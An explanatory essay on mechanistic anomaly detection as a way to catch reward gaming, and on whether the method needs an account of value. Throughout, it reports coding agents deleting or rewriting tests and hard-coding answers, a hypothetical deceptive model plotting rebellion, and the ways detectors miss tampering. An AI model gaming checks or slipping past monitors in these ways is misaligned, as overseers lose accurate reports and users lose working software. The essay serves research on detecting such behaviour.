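# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a check on reward gaming, and whether it needs an account of value

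## Reward gaming and the proposal to check a model's reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of checking an AI system's outputs by looking at how the system produced them. A detector compares the internal computation behind a new output with the computation behind outputs that people have reason to trust, and flags the new one if it was produced differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the idea in 2022. One problem the method targets is reward gaming, in which a system gets a high score without achieving what its designers meant the score to measure.

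In reinforcement learning, developers let a system attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that the kinds of attempt that earned more reward become more frequent. The reward is usually a proxy, a stand-in for something the developers want but find harder to measure. For instance, they may want working software but reward passing tests, because a test run yields a number. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward as long as the system behaves in some baseline way. The correlation can break down once training pushes the proxy upwards.

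Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a function that should recognise prime numbers but wrongly rejects 7. One of the tests checks the answer for 7, and it fails. The agent can fix the function, rewrite the test to expect the wrong answer, or delete the test file. If the agent is rewarded whenever all the remaining tests pass, it gets the full reward for any of the three.

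This happens in practice. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". To measure how often agents cheat, they altered the tests in two established collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted each task's written description. They told the agents to follow the description and counted every pass as a cheat, since no solution that followed the description could pass. When they changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks from real multi-file software projects and on 2.9 percent of the short algorithmic puzzles.

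Those figures come from tasks designed to be impossible, and the rates are lower on ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that three commercial coding agents hard-coded the tests' answers into their programs on at most 2.1 percent of 145 unambiguous problems, though the share was 22 to 44 percent on nine ambiguous ones. Newer agents still do this. In *SpecBench* (2026), every frontier agent tested passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on hidden tests that combined the same features. One submitted "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a separate category, test-oracle tampering, for agents that change whatever decides correctness.

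Writers use the terms "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" loosely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking as the general term and divides it into reward gaming, where the system exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, find this distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too. Their paper appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. In the broad sense, reward gaming includes both exploiting flaws and tampering, and a hack is one particular learned trick for doing it.

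### The need for a second standard

All of these counts rely on a second standard besides the tests the agents were trying to pass, because passing those tests doesn't by itself show whether an agent gamed them. Zhong and colleagues used the written description of the job, and *SpecBench* uses hidden tests.

The formal definition has the same shape. Call a system's way of behaving a policy, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect to earn under two different reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

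J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ is a gain by one function and a loss by the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1, and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen.

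Safe omissions of that kind are fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one is constant or the two rank all policies alike. This is a severe test, since two reward functions fail it if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not training would ever lead to those policies. But the result rules out the easy answer of finding a simpler reward that is safe however hard one optimises it.

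The definition also needs someone to supply J₂. An account of value is any statement, model or judgement of which outcomes are wanted, independent of the score under examination. For the prime-number function, such an account is easy to supply because everyone agrees on what a prime is and a reviewer can read the changes. For a long plan whose consequences no person can follow, there may be no such account. If developers had a good one that was easy to apply, they would presumably have used it as the reward. Detecting reward gaming therefore seems to require a good account of value, and the gaming was possible because developers lacked one.

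### The diamond in the vault

ARC's approach to this problem started from a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted pictures score well.

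An action sequence can score well because the diamond stays where it is, because a fake has taken its place, or because someone has tampered with the camera. The picture can be the same in all three cases, which makes the score the same too. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any set of sensors. They are also uncomfortable with having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

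They hope to find the missing facts in the predictor itself. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, then its computation must account for the tampering somewhere. They add that the missing facts are ordinary ones, since people need no moral philosophy to understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room.

The obvious next step is to train the predictor to answer questions about the room, but people can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, an answerer that faithfully translates the predictor's information gives the same answers as one that reproduces what a human viewer would believe, so training on those answers doesn't guarantee a faithful answerer.

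ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the title of the earlier report) proposes a method that doesn't use the questions. The method starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears to remain in the vault and, by assumption, always does. It then identifies what in the predictor's computation produces this appearance. This is called the normal reason, and defining it exactly is a separate research problem. When the predictor also shows a diamond for a new plan, the method tests whether the normal reason explains that prediction too.

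In ARC's illustration, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and nothing changes on screen. In the trusted cases, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. During the heist, it stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made the fake reflect light in the same way. The first explanation does not cover the second case, which one can establish without a view on theft. ARC further suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one might as well define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

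The detector here examines why the model predicts a good-looking picture, not whether the plan is clever or strange. For the coding agent, it would examine whether a model predicts that the tests will pass because the function is right or because the tests are rigged.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a list containing a Diamond object in a short Python program. The paper uses "measurement tampering" to mean reward gaming in which a system manipulates several measurements so that they falsely show a good outcome. A "protector" and a "robber" each execute a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and the vault's printed description. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector's code has already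 overwritten the other two checks so that they pass whatever is in the vault. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. An agent that rewrites its unit tests is also tampering with measurements, with the test suite in place of the vault's camera. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers games its reward too, but it leaves the measurements alone.

### Judging widgets without knowing what a bad one is

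Mark Xu, who wrote the vault report with two co-authors, explained the underlying bet to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP with the example of a factory that makes widgets. The factory's owner does not really know what a bad widget is, but does know that the average widget is good. So, without defining a defect, the owner measures every widget in various ways and refuses to sell any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of the measurements.

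Mechanistic anomaly detection checks pieces of reasoning the way a factory checks widgets, by looking for those that differ from the average. It examines the computation because, in the cases that worry Xu, every outward measurement can look fine, as when a system has corrupted all the cameras and other sensors. The check depends on the average being good, since a factory whose typical widget is cracked would throw away the sound ones. For AI systems, Xu asks for more than a good average. He wants to assume a clean set of cases on which the system never does anything bad, though he grants that the reasonableness of this assumption is open to dispute.

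Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* states the task in general form. A detector watches a function, in practice a neural network, that receives two sets of inputs. On the trusted set, the network's behaviour is normal by assumption, while the untrusted set may contain both normal and anomalous cases. The detector has access to the network, the trusted inputs and perhaps some untrusted inputs, but it gets no labels that mark the bad cases. With such labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) says that the trusted set "serves to define" the normal behaviour from which anomalies depart. For the coding agent, the trusted set might hold the jobs on which a reviewer has read every change and found the tests intact, and the untrusted set would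 be all the work that nobody has read.

An unusual reason differs from an unusual input or output. If a network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, both the question and the answer are new, but Xu would not want a flag as long as the network adds them by the same procedure. In the opposite case, an ordinary output can have an unusual reason. An image classifier may label a picture "airplane" because the picture shows an aeroplane, or because an attacker has trained it to give that label whenever a small checkerboard pattern appears. Keenan and colleagues use such planted responses, known as backdoors, as their main test cases, since researchers cannot reliably obtain models that have started to reason deceptively on their own. Two models can also give identical outputs for identical inputs but compute them differently, as *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*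 (2023) points out, and then no record of inputs and outputs will distinguish them.

The detector therefore has to examine the network's internals, usually its activations, which are the numerical values its internal units take on as it processes an input. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a detector might flag an abnormal mechanism without a satisfactory description of what the mechanism does, although researchers would first need confidence about what counts as a single mechanism. They do not yet have that confidence. Jenner notes that no definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem.

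Experimenters have already tried rough substitutes. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is close to the factory rule. It takes simple readouts from every layer of a language model on easy, trusted questions and fits a many-dimensional bell curve to them, using no examples of bad behaviour. It then scores each new case by its distance from the centre of the curve, adjusted for how widely the trusted cases spread.

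Researchers commonly grade such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold for flagging outputs, so it does not show how many false alarms (flags on outputs that involved no gaming) a given threshold would produce. Where gaming is rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches even at a high AUROC. Computing AUROC also requires knowing whether the wanted outcome really occurred. Roger and colleagues know this because they built the cases, but someone who needs the detector in practice does not.

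The detector never receives an account of value, but the people who grade it need one, and the people who pick the trusted set may need one too. The first question to settle is whether the method avoids the need for an account of value or only requires one earlier and on easier cases. The second is what the method assumes when it treats the trusted cases as "normal". It certainly assumes that those cases contain no gaming, and perhaps also that good outcomes will continue to come about in the same way.

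## What a normal reason is and how an output is tested against it

ARC begins with a function f that takes an input and returns a number. The function combines the AI model with a property of its output that a person has chosen. In the vault example, the property is whether the predicted video shows a diamond. For programming work, the model might predict the results of running the tests on an agent's changes, and f would be the predicted probability that all the tests pass.

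Next comes a dataset D, which is the trusted set. On D, the function has an average value E[f], and individual cases fall above or below it. An explanation, which ARC writes as π (unrelated to the policies written π above), accounts for why f behaves as it does on D. When a new input x* arrives, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons in π and how much comes from something else.

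Suppose the predicted chance of passing averages 0.80 on jobs that a reviewer has checked, and a new job gets 0.98. The detector has to explain the difference of 0.18. The reasons that operate on the checked jobs may explain all of it, for instance because the new change is short and repairs the only fault, and then the prediction would not be suspicious. It would be suspicious if those reasons explained only 0.03 and the other 0.15 came from a part of the model's computation that made no difference on any checked job.

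### Explaining from the weights

There are two ways to explain why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond. One is that developers trained the model to match real footage, in which diamonds stay where they are. ARC calls this the teleological explanation. It is true, but it can't help a detector tell the honest case from the tampered one. If the model correctly predicts the picture from a tampered camera, that is also because developers trained it to predict pictures correctly.

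A mechanistic explanation refers only to properties of the inputs and to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Two networks with the same weights behave identically however they were trained, so it should be possible to explain any behaviour without mentioning training. The explanation will differ between networks even when their predictions agree. A very simple predictor might have objects, including the diamond, as its basic units, with a built-in assumption that their properties last. A more complex predictor might simulate light and atoms, so that the diamond lasts because of the simulated physics.

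ARC wants an argument that estimates a network's behaviour from its structure and that someone can revise by pointing out structure it missed. This is weaker than a proof. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how this approach differs from ordinary testing. Suppose a crude argument from the structure of a function on n-bit inputs puts its average output at 0, but someone runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, because the runs show the output for only those hundred inputs and no structure has been found that connects them to the rest. If the function does always return 1, ARC believes that a short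 explanation of this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving it.

An anomaly detector plausibly needs this, though it looks perverse as statistics. "The model predicts a pass on 98 percent of checked jobs" describes behaviour but no mechanism, so it gives the detector nothing to look for on the next job. ARC concedes that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also doesn't expect people to read the explanations, which an algorithm would use instead. π would be an object in some formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network.

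It also matters what an explanation is allowed to assume. Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some regularities have no deeper cause inside the network. For example, a language model just has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if an explanation can assume that fact, it might also be allowed to assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and then it would explain nothing that a detector could use. A reply from within ARC, posted under the essay in 2026, proposes to assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones, and to explain everything that the network computes from them. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would favor a collection of smaller facts over it. The reply describes this as a plan that ARC could test once it can explain networks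 in purely computational settings, which it cannot do yet.

### The tolerance rule

A large network will rarely have a single normal reason for a prediction. ARC imagines that a thousand different rules of thumb might contribute to the prediction that a picture won't change. Some of the reasons in π may also be bad. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in any trusted case, the model may have given tampering some probability, and the best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering among the other reasons, with nothing in π to mark it as bad.

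ARC deals with this by means of a tolerance, ε. The simplest version concerns a yes-or-no behaviour, such as predicting that the tests will pass, which can come about for N separate reasons. Reason k produces the behaviour with probability pₖ on the trusted set, and no two reasons operate at once. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

(sum of pₖ over the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

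A plausibly good set S has to explain at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. For each new input that shows the behaviour, the detector computes the fraction of the behaviour that each plausibly good set explains, and keeps the smallest. It flags the input if at least one of these sets fails to explain the behaviour.

The rule takes the worst case because nobody knows which reasons are good. The only assumption is that the bad reasons together make up at most ε of the behaviour on D. If so, the good reasons together make up at least 1 − ε, so the complete set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. When a new output comes entirely from a bad reason, that set explains none of it, the minimum is zero, and the detector flags the input. The same happens if the output comes from a mechanism missing from π, since no set of known reasons explains it.

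An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. A model predicts whether a coding agent's changes will pass the tests. On the trusted set, it predicts a pass for one of five reasons, of which four are honest (A, B, C and R) and one is tampering (T). The tolerance is 1 percent, so a set of reasons is plausibly good if it explains at least 99 percent of the predicted passes.

| Why the model predicts a pass | Share of passes on D | Explained by the other four | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Outcome |
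|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent corrected the faulty line | 70% | 30% | No | No flag |
| B: the agent rewrote the function | 25% | 75% | No | No flag |
| C: the agent called a standard library instead | 4.1% | 95.9% | No | No flag |
| R: the agent corrected a wrong compiler setting | 0.4% | 99.6% | Yes | Flag |
| T: the agent changed the tests | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes | Flag |

Four combinations of reasons explain at least 99 percent of the trusted set: all five reasons, all except R, all except T, and A, B and C alone, which explain 99.1 percent. Each combination includes A, B and C, so the check does not flag a pass that the model predicts for any of those three reasons. It does flag a predicted pass that comes from T, because A, B, C and R are enough to explain the trusted set but don't explain this case. It flags a predicted pass that comes from R in the same way, although there is nothing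 wrong with correcting a compiler setting.

With separate reasons like these, the rule flags every reason whose share is ε or less, whether or not the reason is good. Because R is rarer than T, any ε large enough to catch T also catches R. An ε of 0.45 percent would be worse, since it would flag R, the legitimate reason, and miss T, the tampering. If the detector flagged both and new jobs came in the same proportions as the trusted ones, it would flag 0.9 percent of the predicted passes, and four in nine of those flags would be false alarms. Tampering also goes unflagged once its share of the trusted set rises above ε, which becomes the main difficulty when a model games its reward routinely.

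It matters to consider whole sets of reasons, not only single ones, when several reasons contribute to one output. Suppose R and T are each responsible for half of a predicted pass. With ε at 1 percent, a plausibly good set can omit both, because together they make up 0.9 percent, so the minimum is zero. With ε at 0.6 percent, a set can omit only one of them, so the minimum is one half. Someone then has to decide how low the fraction must be to flag the output.

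### What may count as a reason

The rule depends on which subsets of π the detector may consider. ARC wants choosing a subset to resemble picking terms out of a sum. Each term contributes across many inputs, so leaving it out removes its contribution on all of them. ARC warns against allowing a subset to act like a trained classifier that can arbitrarily sort individual cases into good and bad.

To see why, imagine a "reason" of the form "whatever produces passes on every job except this new one". It explains all of the behaviour on the trusted set, so it is plausibly good, and it explains none of the behaviour on the new job. One could build a reason like this for any job at all. The minimum would always be zero and the detector would flag everything. (ARC's sentence on this point has the cherry-picked reason explaining the instance. The rule takes a minimum, so the damage comes from a reason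 that fails to explain it.)

Dividing honest reasons too finely causes a similar problem. If someone divided reason A into a hundred equally common varieties of correcting a faulty line, each would account for 0.7 percent of the passes, and the detector would flag all of them. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera, so the method can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC regards these false alarms as mild and manageable. It suggests making ε small enough, or asking the AI for plans whose reasons occur in roughly their usual proportions. A smaller ε requires a cleaner trusted set, because ε still has to exceed the share of bad reasons in it.

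ARC acknowledges that real networks also don't divide into separate reasons with fixed shares. If two mechanisms produce a predicted pass only when they operate together, there is no obvious way to split the credit between them. ARC hopes to extend the rule to more general explanations, where π′ ⊆ π is a "sub-explanation" that keeps only some of the mechanisms in π. The tolerance works as before, but the extension needs a definition of a mechanism's contribution, and nobody has supplied one for large networks.

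### The circuit version

A more concrete approach treats a network as a graph, in which each node holds an intermediate value and arrows connect it to the nodes that use it. A circuit is a part of this graph that is enough to produce some behaviour. ARC mentions causal scrubbing, a technique from Redwood Research, as another possible way to make "explanation" precise. Causal scrubbing tests whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by replacing the values that supposedly don't matter with values from other inputs and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

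A detector could first search for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on the trusted set when values from other trusted inputs replace everything outside the circuit. It would then make the same kind of replacement for a new input and measure how much the output changed. If the output changed much more than it does on trusted inputs, something outside the circuit had affected it, and the detector would flag the input.

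Suppose the vault's predictor first computes whether the diamond is in place or gone and whether somebody has put a screen in front of the camera, then uses the results to predict the picture. On trusted inputs, the circuit from "diamond in place" to the picture is enough to give the right output, and the part that handles screens has no effect. When a plan involves a screen, that part produces the picture, and the circuit alone no longer gives the right output. The detector only has to identify which nodes were sufficient on the trusted set, so the circuit can be partial and unlabelled.

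The method needs suitable nodes, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the obvious candidates don't divide networks well. Single neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text) each respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and some representations appear to span several layers. If one node takes part in both honest and tampered predictions, the tampering may not involve any nodes outside the circuit.

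This would happen in ARC's example of a video-prediction model that secretly wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it believes its survival depends on doing so, and later it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, including its picture of the world. ARC hopes to separate them by what makes the outputs vary. On the trusted set, the answers vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. In the rebellion, the answers vary because its strategy varies. A list of active nodes might not show this difference, which is a good reason to define anomalies by what accounts for f(x*) − E[f] and treat circuits as an approximation.

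### The search for explanations

No general algorithm exists for finding such explanations in large models. The detectors that experimenters have actually built use cheaper stand-ins.

ARC's recent work concentrates on explaining why a network performs well at all, which is the step before anomaly detection. The test is whether an estimator that uses the network's structure can predict its average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* separates the claim that a suitable explanation π exists from the claim that anyone can find it. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could find π by running alongside training and building up the explanation as the network takes shape, using an amount of computation comparable to that of training.

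Watching training in this way would help to find π, but π would still describe the finished weights, not the training run. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which one researcher gives his own view, adds a reason from cryptography to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of the scrambled code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide their workings like that, an analyst who saw only the weights would, in the worst case, have no hope of understanding them.

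The same overview describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than random testing, on average over random weights. But random weights contain no learned structure, and the 2026 reply to Matolcsi notes that π can be empty for them. π matters for trained networks, where the results cover only very small sizes. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network has ten weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC worked out from the weights that it should err on about one list in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights and handles lists of three. Another, with 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 percent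 of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its sixteen internal units do, but could not use this to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he divides the programme into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding such an explanation for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. In the comments, a reply on ARC's behalf acknowledges that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and calls explaining the *AlgZoo* models a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have derived the accuracy of the 432-weight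 network exactly from its weights, but the code is private and nobody in the thread confirms the result.

The 2026 overview lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan, "mostly on the back burner" while researchers work on explaining why models perform well. According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Its author says he could not begin to explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could explain it in detail, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The tolerance rule therefore specifies a detector that would exist if somebody could produce π.

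### What the procedure takes as given

The calculation uses no value function. The 2026 overview lists "something to align to", a function that scores how good outcomes are, as a separate ingredient from anomaly detection. But someone has to supply f, D and ε before the calculation can start, and decide how finely to divide the reasons.

Choosing f means picking a property whose causes are worth checking, such as a diamond on camera or a full set of passing tests. Choosing D means finding cases in which that property almost always appears for acceptable reasons. Setting ε at 1 percent means claiming that unacceptable reasons produce at most 1 percent of the property's appearances in D, which doesn't require knowing what those reasons are.

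## What "needs no model of value" can mean

The claim that a detector needs no model of value could mean any of four things, each stronger than the last.

1. When the detector checks an output, it consults neither a value function nor the ground truth, meaning whether the wanted outcome really occurred.
2. Nobody has to supply labelled examples of gaming.
3. Nobody has to judge which outcomes are good at any stage of building the detector, including the choice of the trusted set.
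4. Nobody has to make such a judgement to act on a flag.

### What the proposal's authors claim

ARC makes the first two claims. The tolerance calculation includes no information about whether the diamond is really safe in a new case. ARC also wants to do without examples of tampering. Its post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a search for training strategies that use only the fact that tampering is "weird", meaning that it works by a different mechanism. ARC isn't sure this is enough. The post gives about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

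Keenan and colleagues have built a detector that fits these two claims. It makes many small random changes to a network's weights and tracks the loss, a measure of the network's error, on each trusted case and on the new one. If the losses rise and fall together, the cases probably depend on the same mechanism. If the new case's loss doesn't move with the others, the detector flags the case as anomalous. Calculating a loss normally requires the correct answer, but for the new case Keenan and colleagues use whatever answer the network gave, so no one needs to know whether that answer was right. They also assume that the defender has no idea what kinds of anomaly to expect.

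The trusted cases do come with correct answers, however. Known anomalies also influenced the design indirectly. Keenan and colleagues had to test on them to find that one of several ways of combining the scores worked better for classifying images.

ARC doesn't claim that people can build the detector or act on its flags without judging outcomes. Building it relies on someone to prepare a clean enough trusted set. If a detector catches a model turning against its developers, ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the offending case, but warns that this may fail when nobody can supervise such cases adequately. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) proposes flagging anomalous training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. Someone has to judge a signal to investigate it. People can discard flagged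 signals without judging them, but they then lose any good ones that the detector flagged by mistake.

Presenting the method as free of all judgements about good outcomes therefore goes beyond what ARC has said. It also goes beyond the description in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which mentions a reduced need to understand mechanisms but not a reduced need to judge value.

### Detectors that start from known hacks

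A more familiar approach is to teach a detector what gaming looks like. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this for three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hack version on School of Reward Hacks, a published collection of examples in which a model exploits the way its answers are scored.

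They recorded the activations in the last four layers while each version wrote its answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, converted the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the hack version's features from the control version's. To check a new answer, the monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over the text and the four layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

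This monitor fails the second claim, since it can't be built without examples of hacks. But it satisfies the first as fully as ARC's proposal does, because it checks an answer using only activations and fixed weights. The first claim is therefore weak by itself, because a monitor can satisfy it after somebody has already judged what counts as gaming by writing the examples.

The labels are also crude, because every activation from the hack version counts as "hack", even if the answer exploited nothing. The classifier could in principle learn some other difference between the two versions, such as their style. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. GPT-4o's instructions describe a good answer as one that "honestly attempts the task as intended", and applying that description requires a judgement about what somebody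 wanted.

For this comparison they fine-tuned further versions on mixtures the monitor had not seen, containing 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hack examples. The monitor's F1, a score that combines the share of flags that were right with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixtures. It was 1.00 on all three control versions, probably because neither the monitor nor GPT-4o found any hacks there. The mixtures took their hacks from the same collection as the training examples, so the results show that the monitor handled new proportions of a familiar kind of gaming, but not how it would do on an unfamiliar kind. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one benchmark.

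Gaming can also be defined for a detector in words. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave six language models a short definition of reward hacking with four examples, such as deleting tests, and asked them to find hacks in transcripts of coding sessions. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts, of which 249 contain no hack. An AI coding agent wrote the transcripts using a list of 54 kinds of hack that the six models weren't given. Three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

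The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 percent when it read one transcript at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. This rate is an F1 score averaged over the hacked and clean classes, not the share of hacks found. All the models got better at naming the type of hack as the share of clean transcripts in the group rose from 25 to 90 percent.

Deshpande and colleagues call the comparison "anomaly detection", and it does suggest that ordinary cases help a detector notice the odd one. But the models compare what agents wrote and did, not how a network computed it, and nobody certifies any transcript in the group as trusted. The models are also given a definition of gaming and must decide whether each agent was "genuinely solving the intended problem". So even the first claim isn't true of them, because they need some account of what was wanted when they check.

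The models did worst when a hack was not visible in the code's mechanics. In naming the hack, they scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical exploits such as rewritten tests, but between 0 and 0.4 for categories such as style manipulation and information leakage. According to Deshpande and colleagues, this second kind of hack subverts the intent behind a requirement. The models often judged a hack acceptable because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. They also tended to label code as merely bad engineering when it met the letter of a specification but missed its purpose.

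### Facts, values and the purpose of a measurement

"The diamond is in the vault" is a judgement of fact, and "we want the diamond in the vault" is a judgement of value. A thief and the owner can agree on the fact while wanting different things. Christiano and colleagues rely on this difference when they imagine evaluators asking the predictor whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the evaluators can reject the plan because they want the diamond to stay there, even if they don't understand how the tampering worked.

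A reply in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* says that the right answer is roughly the one people would give if the sensors were "working as intended", and that the diamond case needs no further deliberation. This seems right for a diamond and a camera, but "as intended" refers to somebody's intention, and two people can have different intentions for the same camera.

An example from ARC illustrates this, although ARC uses it for another purpose. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica. ARC argues that the atoms are still not in place for the normal reason. They usually stay there because they are stable under small disturbances, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave the arrangement unchanged. A detector that worked as ARC hopes would correctly flag the swap as an unusual cause of the picture.

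Whether the camera has misled the owner depends on why the owner wants the diamond. An owner who wants to keep a family heirloom has lost it without knowing, but one who uses the diamond to cut glass has lost nothing, and the camera correctly shows a usable diamond in the vault. The two owners could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether this was tampering, because they installed the camera to measure different things.

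The same problem comes up in programming. TRACE's list of hacks includes searching the web for the exact problem and copying the solution. This is cheating if the tests are meant to measure the agent's own ability, but it may be sensible if a company wants working software and has the right to use the code. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, and its internal computation could be too. The cases differ in the purpose of the tests, which someone chose before any detector ran.

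Many differences in mechanism have nothing to do with value. ARC suggests testing detectors on a language model that writes about a character who screams. In some stories, the model produces the scream because the character is scared, and in others because the character is excited. A detector whose trusted set held only scared characters should flag the excited ones, though neither reason is worse. A flag means that the mechanism is different, and someone has to add what the measurement was for before the difference can be called tampering.

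The diamond example also makes the facts look simpler than they may be. ARC says in passing that it cares about realistic situations in which humans appear to be safe, and elsewhere it imagines sensors that show smiling faces and an AI system that looks for actions leading to "happy humans". Whether a real person stood in front of the camera and smiled is a plain fact, but people who agree about what happened may still disagree about whether the person was "safe" or "happy", because they disagree about which risks matter or whether a sedated person's smile counts.

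Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that answers to even the narrowest factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, for a very general and powerful AI. If they are right, people could ask an AI system only factual questions, without asking it what is good. But someone would still have to decide which facts count in the utility function and how much.

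### Verdicts on cases and a general account

A reviewer can judge, for each of a hundred coding jobs, that the software works and the tests are intact without saying what makes software good in general. The factory owner in Mark Xu's interview on AXRP (2023) need not have judged even one particular widget.

If any judgement of which outcomes are wanted counts as an account of value, these verdicts are one. A general account would also rank outcomes and apply to new and difficult cases. The formal definition of reward gaming needs something like a general account, because J₂ has to compare policies that nobody has tried.

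The detector doesn't provide J₂. If two outputs both arise for the normal reason, it passes both, even if one is far better than the other. At most, it picks out the outputs whose high scores have the same kind of cause as the high scores on the trusted set. In the vault example, the model that imitates human judgements also starts from verdicts, but it turns them into a score for every possible picture, and the system can then exploit mistakes in those scores.

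A critic can answer that the verdicts still influence everything the detector does. If a reviewer carelessly accepts many deleted tests, the detector will treat deletion as a normal reason. The reviewer also presumably recognised good jobs using a general sense of what good software is, even if nobody wrote it down.

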